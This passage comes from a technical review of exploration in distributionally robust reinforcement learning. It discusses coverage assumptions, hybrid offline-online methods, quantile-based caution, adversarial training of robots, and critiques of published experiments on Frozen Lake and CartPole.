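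1 / (μ_min · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε²).

The difficulty of exploration enters the formula through μ_min. Consider a continuing version of the combination lock with ten steps and four actions, where the learner returns to the start after any mistake and after opening the lock. A policy that acts at random spends a share of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ of its time on each action at the end of the lock. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula then gives about 56 trillion transitions. A policy that already follows most of the combination would need far fewer, but finding such a policy is the problem that exploration bonuses solve. In the two-state example, μ_min is zero for every policy.

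Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*, which later papers cite as Badrinath and Kalathil (2021), make a stronger assumption. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the robust value of a policy as a linear function of features and improving the policy. For every policy π, they assume that there is an exploration policy whose action a_e in each state s satisfies

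γ · q(s′) ≤ b · P(s′ | s, a_e)

for some fixed b < 1, for all next states s′ and for every distribution q that the uncertainty set allows after π's action. Any next state that is possible in the worst case must therefore be possible in training, and with γ = 0.9 the exploration policy must reach it with at least 90% of its highest worst-case probability.

The condition is hard to meet because a single action must satisfy it for all next states at once. In a TV uncertainty set, the adversary can raise the probability of any next state by up to ρ. Because the training probabilities after a_e must add up to 1, the condition can hold only if (S − 1)ρ < 1/γ − 1. With 100 states, ρ must be below about 0.001 for γ = 0.9 and below about 0.0001 for γ = 0.99. Panaganti and Kalathil concede that the assumption "appears restrictive" but need it to show that their value estimates converge.

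Their method also has to describe deviations from an unknown training distribution. It uses a ball of deviations that does not depend on the training probabilities, so some deviations would give a next state a negative probability. For example, the robot's corridor never leads to the gutter in training, but the ball includes deviations that subtract probability from the gutter.

### Adding recorded data

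A fixed dataset can replace part of the exploration. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) presents HyTQ, an algorithm that combines such a dataset with interaction. HyTQ assumes a fail-state and solves the regularised TV problem, in which the adversary is penalised by β per unit of distance.

In each round, HyTQ

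1. follows the policy that looks best under its current Q-function, without any bonus or random actions
2. adds the new transitions to the recorded data and to those from earlier rounds
3. works backwards from the last step, fitting a function g for the cut-off in the dual form and then fitting a new Q-function by least squares.

HyTQ does not need to fit g. The loss for g is the average of (g − V)₊ − g, which equals −min(V, g), so setting g to β, its largest allowed value, always minimizes the loss. HyTQ is therefore ordinary hybrid Q-learning with every next-state value capped at β.

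The method doesn't need bonuses because the two kinds of data correct opposite errors. When the Q-function overestimates an action's value, the learner tries that action and the new data lower the estimate. The learner avoids actions whose values are underestimated, so only the recorded data can correct those estimates. In the earlier two-action example, a learner that only exploited would never return to b after its unlucky early trials. If the recorded data contain many trials of b, they raise its estimated value and the learner switches to it.

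The dataset must therefore cover what the optimal robust policy does. Panaganti and colleagues express this through the errors of candidate Q-functions. For every candidate f, with T f the result of applying the robust Bellman equation to f, they require

Σ_h E_π⋆[ T f_{h+1} − f_h ] ≤ C · Σ_h E_data[ |T f_{h+1} − f_h| ].

The left side averages over the states and actions that the optimal robust policy π⋆ visits in the training environment. C is at most 2 if half of the recorded episodes follow that policy, but can be as high as 100 if only one in a hundred does. The number of episodes in the bound grows with C², so it is 2,500 times as large when C is 100 as when C is 2.

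Recordings of an operator who does well in the simulator may not be enough for HyTQ to learn the optimal robust policy. In the factory, suppose β is 8 and the gutter is a fail-state. The wet ramp then has a robust value of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and the dry corridor has 5.8. An operator who maximises reward in the simulator always takes the ramp, so the recordings contain no trial of the corridor. If HyTQ also starts with the ramp and keeps its initial estimate of zero for the corridor, it never tries the corridor and loses 1.0 per episode. The engineers cannot easily check for this in advance, because they do not yet know the optimal robust policy.

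Coverage of the training environment is enough because the fail-state keeps other states from becoming more common in the worst case. The requirement is much heavier without interaction. The general form of RPQ, the same paper's fixed-data algorithm, needs data on everything any policy might visit in any environment within a certain divergence of the training environment. According to Panaganti and colleagues, extending their hybrid analysis to other distances would require samples from the worst-case environment or lead to errors that grow exponentially with H.

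HyTQ's regret is of order

max(C, 1) · (β + H) · H · √(dK) · log(|F||G|),

where d measures the complexity of the training environment and F and G are the classes of candidate Q-functions and cut-off functions. The theorem prints β + H under the square root, but the paper's sample complexity follows only if the factor stands outside. The bound keeps growing when β exceeds H, although the cap then has no effect and the problem is the ordinary one. For β of order H, the sample complexity is comparable to that of the ordinary hybrid method, so robustness costs little once a suitable dataset exists.

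### Caution that fades as data accumulate

In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) object that exploration bonuses are largest early in learning, when the learner knows least. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters when a robot learns on the factory floor. Their algorithm, AQ-BRMDP, is cautious at first and explores more later.

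The algorithm keeps a posterior distribution over the transition probabilities of each state and action, starting from a uniform prior. In the Bellman equation, it replaces the expected next-state value with a posterior quantile of that expectation. A low quantile penalises uncertainty, while a high one rewards it, much as an exploration bonus would.

Suppose the wet ramp leads either to the loading bay, worth 10, or to the gutter, worth 0, and 60% of the trials have succeeded.

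| Estimated value of the ramp | After 10 trials | After 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20% quantile | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 90% quantile | 7.6 | 6.2 |

A learner given the corridor's value of 5.8 avoids the ramp after ten trials if it uses the low quantile and takes it if it uses the high one. After 1,000 trials, it takes the ramp with either quantile.

AQ-BRMDP recomputes its policy at random intervals. In the k-th interval, the quantile level for a state and action is

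τ_k(s, a) = max{ 1 − c · n_k(s, a) · ln(2k)/√k, τ_min }.

Here n_k is the number of visits to the pair divided by the average over all pairs (counting unvisited pairs as visited once), c sets how strongly the schedule reacts, and τ_min is a floor. The next table gives the levels for c = 1 and τ_min = 0.2.

| Interval k | A tenth of average visits | Average visits | Three times average visits |
|---|---|---|---|
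| 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The level rises over time for all three pairs, and at any time it is highest for the pair the learner has tried least. Late in learning, a high level has little effect on the estimates for well-known actions, because their posteriors are narrow and so all their quantiles lie close together.

Song and colleagues bound the Bayesian regret, which is the expected loss relative to the best policy in the true environment, averaged over environments drawn from the prior. After T steps, it is of order

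[ √(SAT) + c · SA · √T ] / (1 − γ)²,

apart from logarithmic factors, the effect of τ_min and a term that does not grow with T. The second part is the price of early caution. With 100 states, 4 actions and c = 1, it is 20 times the first. Setting c = 1/√(SA) makes the two equal and matches the best Bayesian methods in the dependence on S, A and T. But c is then 0.05, and an action with average visits never has a quantile level below about 0.95. The learner is optimistic about it from the start. Song and colleagues suggest this setting for users who do not put early robustness first.

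A Bayesian bound also allows high regret in environments that are unlikely under the prior, so it is weaker than a bound that holds for every environment. The early caution also gives only a weak guarantee for a whole policy. Song and colleagues prove that, for a fixed quantile level τ and S states, a given policy's true value is at least its calculated value with posterior probability at least (1 − τ)^S. For 16 states and τ = 0.2, this lower bound is only about 3%. Raising it to 90% requires reducing τ to about 0.007.

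Their second regret bound, of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)², uses the best policy at the quantile level τ_min as its benchmark. They call this robust regret, but it differs from the robust regret of the earlier sections because the posterior describes one fixed environment. As the learner collects data, every quantile approaches the ordinary value in that environment.

With enough simulator data, both quantiles for the ramp approach 6.0, so AQ-BRMDP ranks the ramp above the corridor, which is worth 5.8. But the corridor is still the robust choice at ρ = 0.1, because simulator data cannot rule out a slicker floor in the factory.

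### Letting an adversary disturb training

An adversary can supply some of the missing experience directly. In the two-state example, suppose it pushes the learner into the bad state with probability 0.1 at the first step. In 1,000 episodes, the learner visits the bad state about 100 times. If the learner divides these visits equally between the two actions, it tries each about 50 times, which is ample to distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.2.

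Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train such an adversary alongside the learner. The adversary applies forces to chosen points on a simulated robot, such as the feet of a walking robot, and earns the negative of the learner's reward. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The learner improves its policy while the adversary's policy stays fixed.
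2. The adversary improves its policy while the learner's policy stays fixed.

The forces stand in for errors in the simulator. When a one-legged hopping robot touches the ground, the trained adversary pulls it upward, which reduces friction much as a slick floor would. A limit on the force serves the same purpose as ρ. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable or the task becomes impossible.

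The adversary learns where disturbances do the most harm, so engineers do not have to list the dangerous states, as they would if they reset the simulator by hand, but they do need control over the simulator. Pinto and colleagues describe giving the adversary "super-powers", such as the ability to suddenly change the robot's mass or the floor's friction. Wang and Zou point out that this kind of training relies on a simulator whose transitions can be altered, whereas their own method only observes them. The learner in the interactive protocol of the earlier sections could not collect the extra data that such a simulator provides.

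The method does not guarantee that the final policy is close to the best robust one. The adversary, like the agent, learns by trial and error, so it can miss a weakness. Alternating between the two players may also never converge. The safe policy for the rival robots at the crossing was to toss a coin, but if each robot in turn learns the best response to the other's current policy, they switch between left and right forever.

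On five simulated tasks, Pinto and colleagues compared their method with the same learning algorithm without an adversary, training 50 policies for each task. On four tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average, even without disturbances. The difference between the best single policies was less clear. Training with an adversary raised the best reward from 5,418 to 5,854 for a two-legged walker but lowered it slightly, from 3,614 to 3,590, for the hopper. Adversarially trained policies were also more robust to changes in mass and friction, though these tests used the same simulator.

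Later work has changed the number and strength of the adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) uses a group of adversaries and updates only the few that currently do the most damage. In its tests, training with a single adversary protected reasonably well against random noise, but training with the group protected better against a learned adversary. Updating every adversary in the group worked badly, even against the worst one in that group.

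*LiRA* (2024) applies the idea to a real robot and adjusts the disturbance automatically. The disturbance stayed near the normal noise level for the first half of training, while the robot learned the basic dynamics, and then grew stronger. During debugging, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame, which illustrates why most of this work stays in simulation. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) includes tests with forces of 4 and 6 on methods trained with forces of at most 2.5.

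### Exploring only for the final policy

When a robot trains entirely in a simulator before it is deployed, only its final policy matters. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies this task, called policy identification, for ordinary reinforcement learning. An algorithm needs rules for exploring, recommending a policy and stopping. Because losses during training do not count, it can try an action that is probably bad if the result would help it choose between two good policies.

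*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a learner that explores and collects data without seeing rewards. The learner then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy without further interaction with the environment. To prepare for any reward function, it has to visit every significant state and try each action there often enough. A state is significant if some policy reaches it with more than negligible probability.

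A robust planner could in principle use such a dataset too, since it needs ρ only after the data are complete. If a TV problem has a fail-state, having no data on the states that exploration neglects should do little harm. But with KL and chi-square sets, those states can determine the outcome. In the braking example, reward-free exploration would treat the escape lanes as insignificant and collect no data on them, although the robot always ends up there in the worst case.

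## What the experiments show

Researchers have tested the interactive algorithms only on small simulated problems. The ORBIT tests in the table are by He and colleagues, and the others are by Ghosh and colleagues.

| Test | Algorithm | Size | Compared with | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky state | ORBIT | 6 states, 10 actions, 3 steps | Optimal policy | 50 |
| Five states | ORBIT | 5 states, 5 actions, 3 steps | Non-robust version | 20 |
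| Frozen Lake | ORBIT | 16 states, 4 actions, 25 steps | Non-robust version | 20 |
| Gambler's problem and Frozen Lake | ORVIT | 40 or 80 steps in Frozen Lake | UCBVI, ORBIT | 10 |
| CartPole | RFL-TV | Continuous states, 2 actions, up to 500 steps | Three ordinary learners, OPROVI-TV | 3 |

### A rare state that matters more after the shift

The risky-state test checks whether ORBIT's policy gets worse as the visitation ratio C_vr grows. It uses the small environment described earlier, in which training leads to a risky state with probability x and otherwise to a safe branch worth ½, and C_vr = 3 + 1/x. In the risky state, one of the ten actions earns a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and the other nine earn it with probability ½.

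He and colleagues then evaluate the policy after a total variation (TV) shift of ρ = 1/3, which makes the risky state more common and lowers the chances of success there to ½ and 1/6. The best policy earns ½ on average in this environment for every x.

After 1,000 training episodes, the learned policy falls further below the optimum as C_vr rises towards 20. A count of visits explains why.

| | C_vr = 5 | C_vr = 20 |
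|---|---|---|
| Visits to the risky state in training | 500 | 59 |
| Visits per action, if equal | 50 | 6 |
| Loss from a wrong action in training | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Loss from a wrong action after the shift | 0.28 | 0.13 |

In this small example of the information deficit, six trials of each action are too few to reliably tell a success rate of 5/6 from one of ½. At C_vr = 20, the loss from the resulting mistake is almost seven times as large after the shift as in training.

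The test is weaker evidence that C_vr is the right measure of difficulty. The highest ratio occurs in a final state without reward, where no decision remains, and the ratio in the risky state is only a third as large. Lowering x also reduces the number of visits while raising C_vr. Changing ρ with x fixed would separate the two effects.

The shifted environment is also milder than the worst one ORBIT's TV formula covers. Under this formula, the adversary can send the learner from the safe branch to a state without reward with probability 1/3, which would lower the branch's value from 1/2 to 1/3. He et al. leave the safe branch unchanged, so their expression for C_vr holds only if the adversary cannot introduce new next states.

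### What a robust policy gives up

In the five-state test, the learner first chooses between a small immediate reward and a better chance of high reward later. The actions are numbered from 0 to 4, and action a gives an immediate reward of a/20. It leads with probability 0.5 − a/10 to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and with probability 0.1 to a worthless state, which gives no reward from then on. Otherwise the learner moves to a middle state, from which it can get little reward. The test environments move a share q of the good state's probability to the worthless state.

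The published probabilities and rewards determine the exact value of each opening action, if the learner acts as well as possible afterwards:

| Perturbation q | Action 0 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

The best non-robust policy starts with action 0, while the best robust policies for the TV, KL and chi-square sets in the test all start with action 4. Their values cross at q = 0.61, which agrees with the experimental finding that all the robust policies beat the non-robust one once the perturbation exceeds 0.6. Below that level, the robust policies earn less reward than the non-robust one, by up to 0.49 per episode when the environment does not change.

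Exploration plays little part in this result because the important decision comes at the start of every episode, so the learner has 1,000 opportunities to try five actions. The test shows that planning for the worst case works when the learner has enough data, but not whether it works when data are scarce.

Frozen Lake is harder to explore. The learner crosses a slippery grid with holes and earns a reward of 1 only if it is at the goal near the end of the episode. In training, it moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. The test environments reverse its chosen direction with probability up to 0.3.

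When this probability is 0.1, the average reward of ORBIT's successive policies settles within 1,000 training episodes. Across all test levels, the robust versions beat the non-robust one "in most cases", according to He and colleagues.

The TV result does not confirm ORBIT's regret bound, because C_vr is infinite here. A TV adversary can send the learner into a hole on the first move, which cannot happen in training. But the holes are fail-states, so the condition behind OPROVI-TV holds, which explains why training data can be enough.

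The Frozen Lake test also measured training time. The constrained chi-square version took longest, followed by the regularised chi-square version. Constrained TV was not much slower than regularised TV because it uses the sorting method described earlier. These times depend partly on the implementation, which stores and reuses the results of earlier optimisations.

### Neural networks on CartPole

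In CartPole, the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. Ghosh and colleagues trained RFL-TV, the neural-network version of their general method, for 500 episodes in the unaltered simulator. They then tested the policy with random actions, a weaker push or a different pole length.

The experiments compared RFL-TV with three ordinary learners. DQN is a standard deep Q-learning method, GOLF is an optimistic method for general function classes, and GOLF-DUAL adds RFL-TV's second network to GOLF but sets the radius to zero.

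| Change in the test | Average return of RFL-TV | Average return of ordinary learners |
|---|---|---|
| Push weakened by 40–80% | 150–400 | DQN below 260, GOLF versions mostly 60–380 |
| Pole length 25–200% of normal | Near 500 | Best learner 330–480 |

When some actions were random, RFL-TV's return was reportedly 30–60% higher than DQN's and 15–30% higher than the best ordinary learner's. The paper also reports that RFL-TV's return was almost twice DQN's when 30% of actions were random, which is outside the 30–60% range.

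These gains are hard to interpret because of how Ghosh and colleagues chose their settings. They tried six radii and three values of the slack parameter, which controls how much of the robust correction remains during training. They write that they chose the radius by performance in the unaltered simulator, which would have given a single radius, but they use 0.6 for random actions and 0.5 for the other changes. They also report the best slack for each type of change, so their choice of settings was based partly on the test results.

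A slack of zero worked best under random actions. At zero slack, a perfectly trained second network cancels the robust correction and leaves ordinary Q-learning, as explained earlier. The advantage in that test may therefore come from imperfect training or from other differences between the algorithms. Widening the second network also raised returns, by roughly 40% to 250% depending on the change, but this does not show that the network had learned the correct worst case.

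Three training runs is a small number for deep reinforcement learning, where results can vary greatly with the random seed. Each run contributes 20 test episodes, and the confidence intervals combine variation across runs and episodes. If the calculation treats the 60 episodes as independent, it understates the uncertainty, because they come from only three learned policies.

RFL-TV also outperformed OPROVI-TV, by about 100% to 400% under random actions at ρ = 0.6. Ghosh and colleagues describe OPROVI-TV as an exact solver and take the result as evidence that their network approximates the robust solution. But no method can beat an exact solution on the robust criterion, and the test instead measures how long the pole stays up in particular environments.

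With a fail-state and ρ = 0.6, the TV worst case discounts a reward ten steps later to about a ten-thousandth of its value, so an exact robust planner gains almost nothing by preventing a fall that far ahead. Its low return in CartPole is therefore consistent with a correct solution. OPROVI-TV also needs a finite table, so its result depends on how coarsely the experimenters divided CartPole's continuous states.

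### Which test environments the guarantees cover

A policy's robust value is a lower limit on its expected reward only in environments inside the uncertainty set. In the five-state test, the sets have radii of 0.5 in TV distance, 0.5 in KL divergence and 1 in chi-square divergence. The largest perturbation changes the transitions of action 4, which the robust policy takes first, by 0.1, 0.14 and 0.2 respectively, so all three sets cover this change. The same perturbation changes the transitions of action 0 by 0.5, 1.08 and 3, which only the TV set covers, but this does not matter for a policy that never takes action 0.

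In Frozen Lake, whether the uncertainty set covers the test environment depends on the distance used to define the set. If the reversal probability is p, the test environment moves 0.9p of the transition probability from the cell ahead to the cell behind. The TV set, with a radius of 0.15, covers this change up to p = 0.17, about half of the tested range. In an open part of the grid, the learner never moves backwards in training, so no KL or chi-square set of any radius covers even a small reversal probability. The guarantees for the KL and chi-square versions therefore do not explain the cases where they do better than the non-robust version.

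In CartPole, replacing a share p of the actions with random ones changes the actual move with probability p/2. This is at most 0.5, so the TV set of radius 0.6 covers every level. The radius of 0.5 does not cover a weaker push or a different pole length. CartPole's physics is deterministic, so such a change leads to a slightly different next state at almost every step, and the TV distance is then 1, however small the change. TV distance describes small physical changes poorly because it ignores how close two states are.

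The ORVIT tests avoid the problem because they measure robust regret directly.

### Whether the exploration method makes a difference

Most of these tests compare a robust learner with a non-robust one, so they cannot show which exploration method is better. Only the ORVIT tests compare two exploration methods under the same robust objective. Ghosh and colleagues ran ORVIT and ORBIT on the same chi-square and KL problems, with UCBVI as a non-robust baseline.

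One test environment is the gambler's problem, in which a player bets on a biased coin until the money reaches a target or runs out. The other is Frozen Lake, with episodes of 40 and 80 steps. In both, ORVIT reportedly had the lowest robust regret and needed the fewest episodes to reach a given accuracy, with a larger advantage in longer episodes.

This comparison is the most relevant to exploration, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. A bonus depends on constants that experimenters can choose, and Ghosh and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they set them for either algorithm. They also write that the advantage is clearest at "higher accuracy levels, i.e., for larger values of ε", although a larger ε means lower accuracy.

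Ghosh and colleagues report that the regret of UCBVI, like that of the robust algorithms, grows sublinearly with the number of episodes. But UCBVI converges to the best ordinary policy. If that policy has a lower robust value than the best robust one, UCBVI's regret must eventually grow by a fixed amount per episode. Either the runs ended before this became visible, or the ordinary policy was already nearly robust in these environments.

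The curves cannot confirm the regret bounds either. For KL sets and 40 steps, ORVIT's bound contains a factor of about 10^695, so any curve an experiment could produce would lie below it.

ORBIT's experiments use much smaller bonuses than its theory requires. In Frozen Lake, with 16 states and 25 steps per episode, the theoretical TV bonus after n trials is about 6,100/√n if the allowed failure probability is 0.1. Even if the learner used all 25,000 steps of the experiment on one action in one state, the bonus would still be about 39, above the largest possible value of 25. The algorithm in the theorem would therefore treat every action as equally promising until the end of the run.

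He and colleagues instead tuned a bonus constant between 0.001 and 1, and the chosen values for Frozen Lake were all 0.01 or less. They write the practical bonus as this constant divided by √K. If K is the number of episodes, as elsewhere in their paper, every action receives the same bonus, so it does not direct exploration. They may have meant K to be the number of visits, but the bonus would still be at most 0.01. The good results in Frozen Lake therefore provide little evidence that ORBIT's exploration bonuses are useful.

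Nor can Liu and Xu's simulation confirm their theorem for linear models, since it violates the coverage assumption.

### Continuous control and robots

A brief search found no tests on robots, or with continuous actions, in which a distributionally robust learner collects its own data only in the training environment. Such tests may exist, but the closest work uses other sources of data.

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a KL-robust method on five continuous-control tasks. Under common perturbations, the method earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of soft actor-critic, the ordinary algorithm it extends. Because it learns from recorded data, the result shows that robust training can help in continuous tasks once a dataset exists, but not that a learner could have collected that dataset by itself. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*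 (2026) also starts from recorded transitions, fits a model of the training environment to them once, and then keeps the model fixed. The real-robot experiment in *LiRA* doesn't test learning from the training environment alone either, because an adversary disturbed the robot during training.
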